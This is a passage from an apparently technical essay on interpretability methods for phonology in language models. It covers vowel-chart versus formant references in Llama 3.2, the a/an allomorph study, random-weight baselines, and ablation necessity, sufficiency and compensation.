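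Neither result counts against the other reading, because tongue movements shape the sound. In the vowels that Strycharczuk and colleagues studied, for example, a model that copied F2 exactly would correlate at 0.94 with the tongue's front-to-back position, even though its only information about the tongue came from the sound. Tongue height correlated less strongly with F1, so height offers a better chance of telling the two readings apart.

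The question can't be settled from the feature names either. Muller and colleagues, who use similar directions to assess speech disorders, list tongue height as the basis of "high" and "low", while Choi and colleagues check features with the same names against F1. Both teams compute each direction by sorting vowels into two groups and subtracting the averages, and the traditional chart would give much the same groups whether it describes tongues or sounds. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only PanPhon's feature system, which they say makes it hard to tell whether a vector captures a coherent phonological feature or just a consistent phonetic difference.

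A better test would be to predict the tongue movements from a description of the sound alone, then check whether adding the model's features improves the prediction. An improvement would suggest that the model makes articulatory information easier to extract than that description does. It wouldn't show that the model contains information about the tongue that the recordings lack, since the recordings were its only source.

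### References that are not theories of speech

Llama 3.2 learned from text, so its most serious rival references may have nothing to do with tongues or formants. McLaughlin and colleagues used the IPA chart as the reference for its vowels, but several other arrangements are plausible:

| Reference | Two vowels are close if | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Articulation | speakers make them with similar tongue positions | ultrasound or MRI measurements |
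| Sound | they have similar formants | recordings, on a stated scale |
| Spelling | writers often use the same letters for both | a pronouncing dictionary |
| Rhyme | poets and songwriters often pair them in near rhymes | poems and lyrics |
| Word co-occurrence | they occur in words that appear in similar contexts | word vectors learned from text |
| Written theory | phoneticians describe them in similar terms | textbooks and the chart itself |

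A reference based on spelling would differ from the chart in some places. The letter "i" usually stands for the vowel of "bit" or the diphthong of "bite". If the labels split that diphthong into /a/ and /ɪ/, this reference would put /a/ close to /ɪ/. The split labels alone could explain why /a/ is out of place on Llama's map, but spelling would shift /a/ in the same direction.

Perfect rhymes only show whether two words have the same vowel, so they could help a model sort words into vowel groups but not order the groups by height. To order them, the model would need near rhymes in which writers pair neighbouring vowels more often than distant ones.

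Word co-occurrence could affect the map through grammar. The ending "-ing" contains /ɪ/, so a probe trained to detect /ɪ/ may partly be detecting verbs that end in "-ing". Averaging over many words won't remove this influence if the vowel is more common in one kind of word.

Liao and Shi provide evidence that access to spelling matters. Because a single token hides the letters of a word, they put slashes between the letters, so that "boy" became "b/o/y", and repeated their rhyme test. The best score rose from 79.8% to 85.1% for Llama 3.1, and from 66.2% to 79.1% for the much smaller GPT-2. ByT5, which has 580 million parameters and always reads text in units no larger than a character, reached 81.0%, slightly better than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did on ordinary text.

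However, these models encode more than spelling, since they recognized rhyming pairs whose endings were spelled differently, which requires some information about how letters correspond to sounds. Liao and Shi also found that models represented sound less well when token boundaries didn't match syllable boundaries. A spelling reference for Llama should therefore account for how its tokenizer splits words. The vowel study used only single-token words, which avoids differences in splitting, but the model's input still doesn't include the individual letters.

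### When the model has read the theory

Llama's training text almost certainly included descriptions of the vowel chart, since encyclopedias, dictionaries and language courses all explain it. A match with the chart could therefore come from what phoneticians have written.

In *Tonguescape*, Sakajo, Sakai and colleagues (2025) show how well a model can reproduce the written theory. They asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model that handles text and images, how to pronounce /i/. It correctly described a high front unrounded vowel and explained where to put the tongue. When they gave it written descriptions of the tongue positions for five vowels, such as "high, front", it named the right vowel every time.

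The researchers then showed GPT-4o MRI images of Japanese speakers producing the same five vowels. It identified the vowel in 20.9% of the images, when guessing would give 20%. A linguist identified 61.8%. With a labelled example of each vowel, GPT-4o reached 37.3%.

GPT-4o could thus give the textbook account but couldn't apply it to a picture of a tongue, as one would expect if the account came from text. This result isn't proof, because the model may have been bad at reading MRI images, and newer models may do better. But its correct answers in words show that a model can reproduce the theory without any experience of speech.

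It is less clear how textbook descriptions of vowels would affect how Llama rhymes. The model would have to connect an ordinary word such as "leet" with the symbol /i/, connect the symbol with the words "high" and "front", and then use that description to find a rhyme. Dictionaries could supply the first link and textbooks the second, but the model doesn't need "high" or "front" to find a rhyme. The position of /a/ is also evidence against simple copying, which would have put that vowel low and front, as the textbooks do.

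One way to test whether the model is echoing phonetics texts is to compare its representations of ordinary words with those of the IPA symbols. If the chart's pattern comes from these texts, it should be clearer for the symbols than for words like "leet". Training a small model on text without any descriptions of vowels would be a more decisive test, but it would take more compute. If the pattern still appeared, echoing could not fully explain it.

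If Llama were echoing the chart, the match would still be a real fact about Llama, because the chart's pattern would be somewhere in the model. But McLaughlin and colleagues could no longer treat the match as a sign that Llama had derived the pattern independently, and phoneticians could not count it as further evidence for the chart.

### Putting the references on one scale

Separate scores are hard to compare. In wav2vec 2.0, another speech model, one probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and another identified the speech sound with 70.3%. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Decodability* that this doesn't mean more of the model's numbers represent speakers than speech sounds, because the two tasks differ in difficulty and in how many answers are possible.

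Shen and colleagues reverse the usual direction. They predict a model's activations from several references at once, then leave out one reference and see how much worse the prediction gets. If U is the share of the variation in the activations that the prediction fails to explain, the contribution of a reference is

contribution = U(without the reference) − U(with all references)

The two directions can give very different results. Shen and colleagues trained a version of wav2vec 2.0 to recognize speakers. A probe could still identify speech sounds from its top layers more accurately than always guessing the most common sound. But removing the phonetic reference hardly affected the prediction of those layers, so phonetic information accounted for very little of what they contained.

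They also compared syntax with word vectors, which are based largely on the contexts in which words occur. Both helped predict BERT's activations, and the word vectors helped more. This doesn't establish that words matter more than syntax, because a reference with more numbers, or more detailed ones, has an advantage. When the researchers replaced the estimated probability of every speech sound with only the most likely sound, the phonetic reference fitted worse.

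The method could show whether adding the IPA chart to spelling and word co-occurrence improves predictions of the outputs of Llama's rhyming head. A researcher would predict the outputs for several thousand words, first from all the references and then without the chart. Tongue positions and formants would be harder to separate. If a vowel has the same values in every word, ten vowels provide only ten distinct points on each reference, however many words the researcher uses. Any reference with nine independent numbers per vowel could then reproduce the vowel averages perfectly. The rival references should therefore have the same number of dimensions, for example two for the tongue and two for the formants.

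References that overlap can each look unimportant when removed separately. If tongue position and F2 carry nearly the same information, removing only one will change little. Removing both shows how much they contribute together, but not how much each contributes.

### Does a better score show that a theory is true?

Someone might argue that a model offers an impartial test of competing theories. HuBERT wasn't given phonological features in training, so if its representations match one theory more closely than another, perhaps that theory describes something real. Kuznetsov and Gurevych suggest using probes to compare annotation schemes empirically, and Choi and colleagues conclude that phonological features can emerge from regularities in sound.

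The conclusion about emergence is reasonable because it concerns what a learner can find in recordings. Ranking the theories is harder to justify. UD scored higher than SUD in Italian and lower in Basque, yet both schemes are supposed to work across languages. Kulmizev and colleagues also used SUD trees converted from the UD ones. If rules can convert one description into the other, a higher score may only mean that one format suits the probe better.

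The training data can also bias the result. A speech model is trained on sound without data on tongue movements, so a close match with formants is unsurprising and provides little evidence about how people control their vowels. A text model may match a theory because its training data included descriptions of that theory, or because English spelling happens to follow a similar pattern.

A better score could still give a theory some support if the training data did not include the theory, the advantage held across different models and probes, and the theory made a claim that the model's data could bear on. For example, a speech model could help show that the sound of vowels is enough for a learner to discover the categories "high" and "low". If Llama's vowels matched F1 better than tongue height, we would learn something about Llama, but this would not settle the dispute between Ladefoged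 and Fischer-Jørgensen. Their dispute is about human speech, which phoneticians can study directly by measuring tongues and testing listeners.

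## Using the cases on which the references disagree

Rival theories usually resemble each other because they have to account for many of the same facts. A model that matches one will tend to match the others too, so a good overall fit is poor evidence of which one it follows.

Suppose the IPA chart and a table of formants correlate at 0.9 over some set of vowels, and a model correlates at 0.8 with the chart. If r is the correlation between the two references and s is the model's correlation with the first, its correlation t with the second must satisfy

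rs − √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)) ≤ t ≤ rs + √((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

Here rs is 0.72 and the square root is about 0.26, so t is between about 0.46 and 0.98.

The formula comes from treating each list of vowel positions as an arrow, measured from the list's average. The correlation between two lists is then the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Correlations of 0.9 and 0.8 correspond to angles of about 26 and 37 degrees. The third angle must be between their difference, 11 degrees, and their sum, 63 degrees, so the third correlation must be between 0.46 and 0.98.

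A researcher who has compared the model only with the chart therefore can't tell whether the formants fit the model much worse than the chart does or almost perfectly. Even a model that copied the formants exactly would correlate at 0.9 with the chart, which would look like strong support for the chart.

Scoring the model against both references helps, but not every vowel contributes to the comparison. Put the model's values m and the references' values a and b on a common scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then, over n vowels,

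(correlation with a) − (correlation with b) = (1/n) Σ mᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

A vowel that has the same position on both references adds nothing to this sum, so only the discriminating cases affect the difference. The other vowels just make both matches look stronger. Overall scores are also imprecise when there are few vowels. With ten vowels, treated as a random sample, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.34 to 0.95. It makes more sense to find the discriminating cases first and look at what the model does with them.

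### Testing "hour" and "university"

English speakers say "a" before a consonant sound and "an" before a vowel sound. A word's first letter usually matches the type of sound it starts with, but "hour" starts with a vowel sound and "university" with a consonant sound. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Sangwoo Kim and Sangah Lee used such exceptions to test three small models: Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion and Gemma 3 with 1 billion.

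The first label is based on sound and comes from a search of up to 500,000 Wikipedia articles. It covers single-token words that follow "a" or "an" at least 30 times, and the same one of the two at least 95% of the time. Words that follow "an" count as starting with a vowel sound. The second label depends only on whether the first letter is a, e, i, o or u. For Llama, the two labels agree on 8,934 words and conflict on 41.

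An overall score would be useless here because a model that went only by the first letter would match the sound labels on 99.5% of the words. So Kim and Lee fitted a linear classifier to the embeddings of the words on which the labels agree, and tested it on the words on which they conflict, where the first-letter rule never matches the sound labels.

| Model | Words used for fitting | Exceptions classified by sound | Missed |
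|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 8,934 | 41 of 41 | none |
| Qwen 2.5 | 8,915 | 39 of 41 | "heir", "honors" |
| Gemma 3 | 9,873 | 49 of 50 | "hei" |

Always guessing "consonant sound" would have been right on about 29 of the 41 exceptions (71%), and the classifier did much better than that. It also can't have learned a subtler spelling rule from the words it was fitted on, because every word among them that begins with "u" starts with a vowel sound.

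The classifier's weights define a direction d in the embedding space. Kim and Lee removed this direction from every embedding and fitted a new classifier. It did no better than chance, so they concluded that the information lies along a single direction. In fact it did worse than chance, getting 41% right in cross-validation for Llama, compared with 61% for classifiers fitted to shuffled labels. This is probably because they used the same words to find the direction and to test what was left, so the claim that nothing remains is less secure than the results on the exceptions.

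### Five hundred invented tokens

Kim and Lee tested whether the models use this direction by adapting the "wug test", which Jean Berko introduced in 1958. Berko asked children to form the plurals of made-up words such as "wug". The children had never heard "wugs", so they couldn't have memorized it.

Kim and Lee drew 500 random embeddings with the same average and pattern of variation as those of the real words. They removed each one's component along d, leaving z̃, and added back a chosen amount α:

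z(α) = z̃ + αd

The researchers assigned the result to an unused token and asked the model to translate a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ___", with that token in the blank. Chinese doesn't distinguish "a" from "an", so the source sentence didn't indicate which article to use. They then compared the probabilities of "a" and "an" after "I saw".

The models almost always preferred "a" when α was near the average for words that start with a consonant sound. They mostly preferred "an" when α was near the average for words that start with a vowel sound, though less strongly. Kim and Lee suggest that the preference for "an" was weaker because "a" is far more common in English. Only α changed within each set of variants, and an invented token has no letters, so a change of spelling can't explain the switch from "a" to "an". By contrast, changing the vowel of "leet" in the rhyming experiment may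 also have changed the spelling that the model worked with.

The same method worked in Korean, Turkish, Italian and French, each with a different model. In French, moving an invented noun along the direction shifted the model's choice between "l'" and the full forms "le" and "la".

A model writing in English must choose an article before the noun. Kim and Lee tested whether the model's running list already contains information about the noun when it chooses the article. They fitted a rotation that maps the list at that position to the list at the next position, where the model predicts the word after the article. In late layers, the actual word was among the five most likely tokens about 90% of the time. This is higher than it would be in ordinary text, because they kept only cases in which the model's top predictions were correct for both the article and the word after it. Still, the same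 method did worse at random positions selected in the same way.

They then reversed the rotation to find the direction corresponding to d at the earlier position. Moving the running list along this direction to the average for the other article changed the model's choice in about 84% to 90% of cases at the best layers. The figure was 86% for Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters. The effect appeared only in the last layers, where the choice of article is nearly complete, so this direction may overlap with one that simply raises the score of "an" relative to "a".

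### What the a/an study leaves open

The study shows that the models don't choose the article by the first letter alone, but not whether they represent sound. This is because the labels come from the use of articles in Wikipedia rather than from pronunciations, and article use and sound agree on nearly every word in the study, including the exceptions.

Training could also lead a model to sort words by article even if the model represents nothing about sound. In the three small models, the embedding that represents a word at the input also determines its score at the output. To predict "hour" after "an" and "university" after "a", the model has to give the two words different embeddings. Training could have placed "hour" correctly just because the phrase "an hour" is common. The invented tokens show that the model can apply the direction to a token it wasn't trained on, but Kim and Lee chose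 the positions of those tokens themselves, so the experiment can't show how real words got theirs.

Some French words could separate sound from article use. "Héros" starts with a vowel sound because its "h" is silent, but French speakers say "le héros", as they would before a consonant. A researcher could leave such words out when fitting the direction and then check which side they fall on.

Kim and Lee also asked the English models directly whether an invented noun starts with a vowel or a consonant sound. Moving the noun along d had only a weak and inconsistent effect on the answers. We would expect this if d tracks the article and not the sound, but Kim and Lee interpret it as a gap between using phonological information and reporting it. They did not ask the same questions about real words, so it is hard to rule out that models this small answer such questions badly.

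### Vowels that could separate the references

The same approach can be applied to vowels by listing pairs on which the references make different predictions:

| Pair | IPA chart | Measured tongue position | Formants | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| /ɪ/ "hid", /e/ "aid" | /ɪ/ higher | /ɪ/ lower in many speakers | F1 of 464 and 412 Hz, so /ɪ/ lower | apart: usually "i" and "a" |
| /ɔ/ "caught", /ɑ/ "cot" | /ɔ/ higher | no consistent order | F1 of 570 and 730 Hz, so /ɔ/ higher | close: "o" can stand for either |
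| /u/ "boot", /o/ "boat" | both fully back | /u/ often further forward | /u/ further forward in some accents | close: "o" can stand for either |
| /i/ and /y/, French "si" and "su" | almost the same place | about the same | lower F2 or F3 for /y/ | apart: "i" and "u" |

The values in the first row are averages of the measurements Noiray and colleagues published for their seven American speakers. Those in the second row are Peterson and Barney's averages for men. The rows come from different speakers, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

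The first pair can show whether a model matches the chart or the physical measures, but not which physical measure it matches. A model that put /ɪ/ below /e/ would disagree with the chart, but could match either the tongue or the sound. The order may also depend on accent. The three speakers with reversed tongue heights had moved to Connecticut from Wisconsin, Indiana or Pennsylvania, while the other four had always lived there. The lecture slides from USC describe the two vowels as similar in F1 and different in tongue shape, so a model that put them at the same height would also be compatible with the sound.

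The second pair, /ɔ/ and /ɑ/, is poorly suited to separating tongue height from sound. Wood's X-rays show no consistent order for the tongue, so no result would clearly support tongue height. If the model puts /ɔ/ above /ɑ/, it agrees with both the chart and the formants. Whether the chart predicts that order depends on how one reads it, since Fischer-Jørgensen would not compare the heights of a rounded and an unrounded vowel. Many Americans also pronounce "cot" and "caught" alike, which makes the labels unreliable.

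The pair /u/ and /o/ tests backness. According to Fischer-Jørgensen, Ladefoged had noted that the tongue is often further forward for [u] than for [o]. *General Northern English*, a study of accents in northern England, compared Leeds, Manchester, Liverpool, Sheffield and Newcastle. It found that the vowel of "goose" was not a back vowel in any of them and was furthest forward in Leeds and Manchester. The vowel of "fool" was further back than that of "goose" in every city, and fully back in Leeds and Sheffield. These comparisons are rough because they use one word per vowel. But in Peterson and Barney's recordings from around 1950, American men had an F2 of about 870 hertz for /u/, which is low enough to make it clearly a back vowel. A formant reference for /u/ therefore has to specify the accent, the decade and the neighbouring sounds.

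### Why rounded front vowels are a cleaner test

The last pair is the most useful for separating tongue position from sound, because /i/ and /y/ differ in lip rounding but hardly at all in tongue position. The prediction needs a specific comparison, such as whether /y/ is close to /i/, as on the chart, or about halfway between /i/ and /u/, as it sounds. The acoustic reference should include the third formant, since F1 and F2 don't always separate /i/ from /y/.

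English has no /y/, so this test needs another language. French spelling separates the two vowels just as the formants do, so if a French model put them far apart, that could reflect either the spelling or the formants. Mandarin also has both vowels, but Chinese characters don't spell them out. A Chinese model would still have been trained on some text in pinyin, the romanized spelling, but much less of it.

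Turkish has /y/ too, but its grammar gives a text model another way to learn which vowels are front. The ending that means "in" or "at" is "-de" or "-te" after a front vowel and "-da" or "-ta" after a back one. Kim and Lee found a direction in a Turkish model that controls this choice. If that model placed /y/ near /i/, the endings could explain the placement as well as tongue position could.

Spelling is easier to separate from sound, even in English, because the two conflict in some words. "Said" has the vowel of "bed" but is spelled like "paid". A researcher could train a classifier to separate the vowels of "bed" and "paid" on regularly spelled words, then test it on "said" and "says". Pairs such as "blood" and "food" or "great" and "treat" allow the same test for other vowels. This test is the closest parallel to the a/an study, but it can't show whether the model's arrangement of vowels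 resembles tongue positions or formants.

### The exceptions on Llama's map

The notable exceptions on Llama's map are /a/, which is at the high end of the front vowels, and /ɪ/, which is unusually far forward. If the map followed the sound or the tongue more closely than the chart does, one of those references should predict these exceptions.

The exceptions count against a simple match with formants as much as against a match with the chart, so they can't help to decide between the two readings. /a/ is a low vowel on the chart, by tongue position and by F1, so all three predict the opposite of what the map shows. The formants also put /ɪ/ further back than its neighbours. F2, which is higher for vowels further forward, was lower in "hid" than in "aid" for all seven speakers that Noiray and colleagues recorded, with averages of 2,216 and 2,418 hertz. In Peterson and Barney's data, it was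 1,990 hertz for "bit" and 2,290 for "beat".

The other explanation is that the labels split diphthongs, so that "cry" contains both /a/ and /ɪ/. This works only if /a/ occurs mainly in diphthongs. McLaughlin and colleagues give no counts, but some indirect evidence suggests that it does. The traditional list of 44 phonemes for British English treats diphthongs as single units and has no separate /a/. The researchers' list also has 44 phonemes but includes /a/, so it must be a different list. But some transcribers of British English write the vowel of "bat" as /a/. If many of the /a/ labels came from words like "bat", the diphthong explanation would be much weaker.

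The share of /a/ labels that come from diphthongs has to be counted, because inferring it from the odd position of /a/ and then using it to explain that position would be circular. A researcher could take every word labelled /a/ in the data used to fit the probe and check how often /ɪ/ or /ʊ/, the vowel of "put", immediately follows the /a/. This requires the original transcriptions, because the probe's labels record which phonemes a word contains but not their order. From the labels alone, "panic", transcribed as /panɪk/, would look as if it might contain the diphthong of "cry".

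McLaughlin and colleagues' plot of the rhyming head's outputs for 2,000 one-vowel words could be used to test the diphthong explanation. They don't say whether "cry" counts as a one-vowel word. If it doesn't, the cluster for /ɪ/ contains words like "bit" and no diphthongs. A cluster that is still too far forward would then be evidence against the diphthong explanation. If "cry" does count, they would have to remove such words and replot the clusters.

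Spelling could cause the same exceptions by linking "bit" with "time", and words that break this link could tell the two explanations apart. "Gym" and "myth" have the vowel of "bit" without the letter "i", while "buy" and "type" have the vowel of "time" without it. A researcher could average the head's outputs for each group of words without using the probe's weights:

| If the cause is | "bit", "tin" | "gym", "myth" | "buy", "type" compared with "time" |
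|---|---|---|---|
| split diphthong labels | back in the charted place | back in the charted place | same place |
| spelling | too far forward | closer to the charted place | different places |
| Llama's own arrangement of sounds | too far forward | too far forward | same place |

Only the last row would support the claim that Llama has a vowel model of its own. The test would be small, because few common words are spelled like "gym", and the letter "y" has its own associations. But that result would still be better evidence than the map's oddness alone, which all three explanations can account for.

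### How to get enough discriminating cases

The a/an study had 41 or 50 conflicting words per model. Conflicts between the vowel chart, tongue position and formants involve whole vowels, so adding a thousand more words like "bit" would make the estimated position of /ɪ/ more precise but would not add another vowel to the comparison.

Counting the distances between vowels instead of the vowels themselves doesn't provide more evidence. Eleven vowels give 55 distances, but on a flat plot only 19 numbers determine them all (two coordinates per vowel, minus three because shifting or rotating the plot doesn't change any distance). If the model disagrees with a reference on ten of the 55, one badly labelled vowel may be the cause, since each vowel is part of ten distances. A permutation test accounts for this dependence but doesn't add evidence.

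Predictions about individual pairs are easier to count. If a model has an even chance of agreeing with each prediction by luck, it will get four out of four right about 6% of the time and five out of five about 3%. The English pairs in the table are too few to reach even the usual 5% threshold. With 20 independent predictions, 15 correct would be enough to reach it.

Researchers should write down the predictions before they look at the model. The published measurements disagree on several pairs, so someone who chooses the accent or the measure of tongue position afterwards could make almost any result look like a match. Researchers should also write down which scale they will use for the formants, how they will treat diphthongs, any vowels they will leave out, and which result would count against each reference.

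Other languages can supply more cases. *Structural Variability Shows Power-Law Based Organization of Vowel Systems* uses 532 samples, covering 357 languages and dialects, from the linguist Becker-Kristal's database of formant measurements. A researcher could search the database for vowels whose order by chart symbol differs from their order by formants. The recordings vary from isolated vowels to running conversation, so the search should compare vowels within a sample. Most of the samples come from nine of the 39 language families, and related languages shouldn't count as fully independent because they often share vowels and spelling habits.

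Testing more models would help show that a result isn't an accident of one training run, but models trained on much the same text can all inherit the same bias. Tongue measurements are harder to find than formant measurements. In 2014 Noiray and colleagues still described such data as scarce, so the articulatory reading can be tested in far fewer languages than the acoustic one.

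## Testing the finding without any reference theory

All the comparisons so far needed a description of vowels, such as a chart, a table of formants or a spelling rule. A researcher who trusts none of these can still check whether an untrained model gives the same result, whether the result holds when the prompt changes, what happens when part of the model is removed, and whether the finding predicts behaviour nobody has looked at yet.

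### Comparing with a model that has learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the photographs, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar problem in AI, where common methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

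The paper's remedy is to repeat the analysis on B copies of the model with random weights. If k of them score at least as well as the trained model, the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold.

One experiment used linear probes to tell positive from negative film reviews. Probes on the trained BERT model did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 random copies at any layer. This is likely because a random network still gives each word its own pattern of numbers, so a probe can learn which pattern goes with "awful". Comparing the trained model with random copies therefore shows what training has added to the information that any network would pass on from its input. A trained model that does no better than the random copies may still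 contain the information.

The Llama study's probe took the embeddings as direct input, so random embeddings were a suitable baseline for it. McLaughlin and colleagues did not apply this baseline to their map, where it would also be informative. A probe fitted to random embeddings still produces a vector for each phoneme. Two of these vectors will tend to point in similar directions if their phonemes often occur in the same words, because the labels are the only source of structure. Splitting diphthongs into two labels could therefore bring the vectors for /a/ and /ɪ/ close together even though the embeddings contain nothing about sound. This result would show that the labels alone can produce the oddest feature of Llama's map.

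The study's sparsity result also needs a baseline. The rhyming head computes 64 numbers, which the model then converts into an output of 2,048 numbers. McLaughlin and colleagues recovered much of the output from only the eight highest and eight lowest of the 64, and suggested that the head has "a kind of sparsity". But if you draw 64 numbers from a bell curve and set all but the eight highest and eight lowest to zero, the cosine similarity with the original list is still about 0.85, where 1 means the same direction. The conversion changes this figure somewhat, but the result is surprising only if it is well above what random numbers would give.

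A baseline can also be too demanding. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that rewrites a model's activations as sums of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. Versions with some parts left random scored almost as well as fully trained ones on how easily the features could be described (0.87 against 0.90) and on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But in one version, each feature could turn up to 37 degrees from its random starting direction, which leaves considerable room for learning. The near tie shows that the scores are poor at detecting a partly random dictionary, not that the trained features are meaningless.

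Their experiment on artificial data is harder to dismiss, because they built the 3,200 correct features into the data themselves. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data.

An intervention should be compared with a baseline that disturbs the model just as strongly. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision model, uses disturbances of the same size in the same place, but unrelated to what that part of the model computed. The rhyming experiment could use random vectors of the same length as c(μ − ξ). If these also turned rhymes for "leet" into words with /ɛ/, there would be little reason to attribute the effect to the phoneme vectors.

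### Changing the seed, the prompt or the model

A finding may also depend on an accident, such as the random seed, which sets the starting point of training or of an analysis. Barez and colleagues recommend repeating an analysis with several seeds, settings and paraphrases of the prompt. If s is the effect of removing a component under one wording, they measure consistency across wordings as

consistency = 1 − (variance of s) / (average of s²)

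and then average this over prompts. Suppose the effects under four wordings are 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. The variance is 0.005 and the average square is 0.255, so the score is 0.98. Effects of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 have the same average but score only 0.61. A steady effect of 0.01 would score a perfect 1, so the researcher has to report the size of the effect as well.

McLaughlin and colleagues used one model and one rhyming prompt, so it is unclear whether the same head matters when someone asks Llama for a couplet.

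We can reasonably predict that another model will have some head that attends to the word that needs a rhyme and passes on information about its sound. Requiring that head to have the same number in every model would be too strict. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which the overall algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size while the components carrying it out changed.

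Stable results can still be wrong. If split diphthongs distort the vowel map, they will distort it in every model that researchers probe with the same labels. Relabelling the diphthongs would reveal the distortion, but running ten more seeds would not.

### Scoring necessity and sufficiency

Researchers can also remove a set of components S and measure how much of a behaviour disappears, or keep S and remove everything else. "Removing" here means replacing activations with reference values, such as zeros or averages. If M is the model's performance, Barez and colleagues define

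necessity = 1 − M(without S) / M(full model)

sufficiency = M(only S) / M(full model)

Here is an invented example of a model that finds a correct rhyme 80% of the time:

| Components S | M without S | Necessity | M with only S | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 76% | 0.05 | 48% | 0.60 |
| Head B | 76% | 0.05 | 44% | 0.55 |
| Both heads | 8% | 0.90 | 60% | 0.75 |

When a model needs at least one of two heads, removing both shows this, but someone who removed one at a time would conclude that neither matters much. Llama's three rhyming heads follow this pattern, since any one of them was enough to restore the original ability.

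The phoneme mover head can have a high patching score even if the model can do without it. Zeroing the head removes its information about the target word, while patching puts in information about a different word, which competes with what the other two heads provide.

A third score, specificity, is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of the effects on all the behaviours tested. Suppose removing both heads lowers performance by 72 percentage points on rhyming, 12 on translation and 6 on arithmetic. The specificity is 72/90, or 0.80. Leaving out translation would raise it to 0.92, so researchers should choose which behaviours to include before they see the results.

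The necessity score also depends on where the scale of M starts. On a test with four answer choices, a model that drops from 80% accuracy to guessing still gets 25% right. Its necessity score is 0.69, although it has lost the whole ability. Subtracting the guessing rate from both accuracies before calculating the score fixes this.

The choice of reference values is a more serious problem. Replacing a component's values with zeros can put a model into a state that never occurs in normal use, where almost any removal may do damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites several studies in which the method of removal changed which components looked important. Researchers can check for this by comparing zeros with averages and with values from other prompts. Barez and colleagues also recommend removing random sets of components of the same size. They report that a circuit, a group of connected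 components that together explain a behaviour, is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically accounts for 60% to 80% of the variation in the behaviour.

### Why causal relevance is not causal role

A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs. Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts their singing at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disturbs downstream regions. A researcher who ran only the silencing experiment could easily conclude that the birds can't sing without the silenced region.

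Language models can compensate for damage within a single run. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measures this in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, by removing some attention heads and comparing the correct answer's actual lead with the lead expected if the rest of the model did not respond. With ten heads removed, the actual lead was 0.97 logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities) higher than expected. Other components supplied 0.51 of this by contributing more to the answer than they did before the removal.

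Some of the rest came from heads that normally lower the score of a word earlier heads have copied. With less copying, they lowered it less. Rescaling can contribute too. If removing a head makes the running list 10% shorter, the rescaling step makes everything that remains about 11% larger, so the answer's score may recover a little even though no other component has taken over the head's job. Rescaling probably isn't the whole explanation, at least in vision models, because *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* found that compensation depended on what the removed block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

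If removing a component causes only a small drop in performance, the component may do little, or other components may have made up for its loss. In Llama, a researcher could test this by removing the phoneme mover head in layer 12 and measuring the outputs of the two similar heads in layer 14. If their contribution to the rhyme grows, they are compensating. If it stays the same, they were already doing enough, and the three heads are redundant.

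Even a large effect wouldn't settle what the phoneme mover head does. It might pass on the sound of the target word, or it might pass on the word's identity, from which later layers compute the sound. Removing the head would spoil the rhyme in both cases. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the proposed operation and deriving what should change, where, and what should stay the same. For example, the head's outputs for "right" and "write" should be nearly identical if it passes on only sound, but should differ if it passes on the word's identity. The head's output includes similar-sounding tokens from other scripts, which suggests that it passes on sound.

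The intervention on "leet" also depends on a theory, though not on the vowel chart. Its vectors come from a probe trained on phoneme labels, so using them means assuming that "leet" and "keen" share a vowel that can be separated from the consonants.

A researcher could test whether Llama divides words in the same way by forming rival directions. One could come from words grouped by vowel spelling, and another from words grouped by which ones the model gives as rhymes for each other. If the rhyme-based directions changed the model's rhymes more reliably than the phoneme vectors did at the same strength, phonemes would not be the best description. The finding relies fairly little on phoneme theory, though, because phoneticians who disagree about what the chart measures all accept that "beat" and "bet" have different vowels.

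### Predicting what the model will do next

A good explanation should help people predict model behaviour they haven't seen. Barez and colleagues propose to measure this gain as the share of correct predictions people make with the explanation, minus the share they make without it. Part of the gain may come from information unrelated to the mechanism, such as a remark that the model does better on common words. Giving another group a plain summary of the model's past behaviour instead would show how much more the explanation helps.

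One observation in the Llama study could be turned into a much sharper prediction. When McLaughlin and colleagues pushed "store" from /o/ towards /ɛ/, the vowel of "bet", small pushes made the model predict words with /i/, the vowel of "beat". The same happened with several other words containing /o/. More generally, for a given pair of vowels, the same third vowel often appeared, whatever the consonants in the starting word.

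The researchers took this as a sign that the vowels have meaningful positions relative to one another. If so, and if the model uses those positions, the vowels that appear on the way should be the ones between the endpoints in the model's own arrangement.

"Between" needs a precise meaning. Suppose that each vowel has a position in the embedding space and that the model rhymes with whichever vowel is nearest. The push then moves a word in a straight line from the position P of its old vowel to the position Q of the new one. A third vowel will appear on the way exactly when there is some vowel K for which

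‖P − K‖² + ‖K − Q‖² < ‖P − Q‖²

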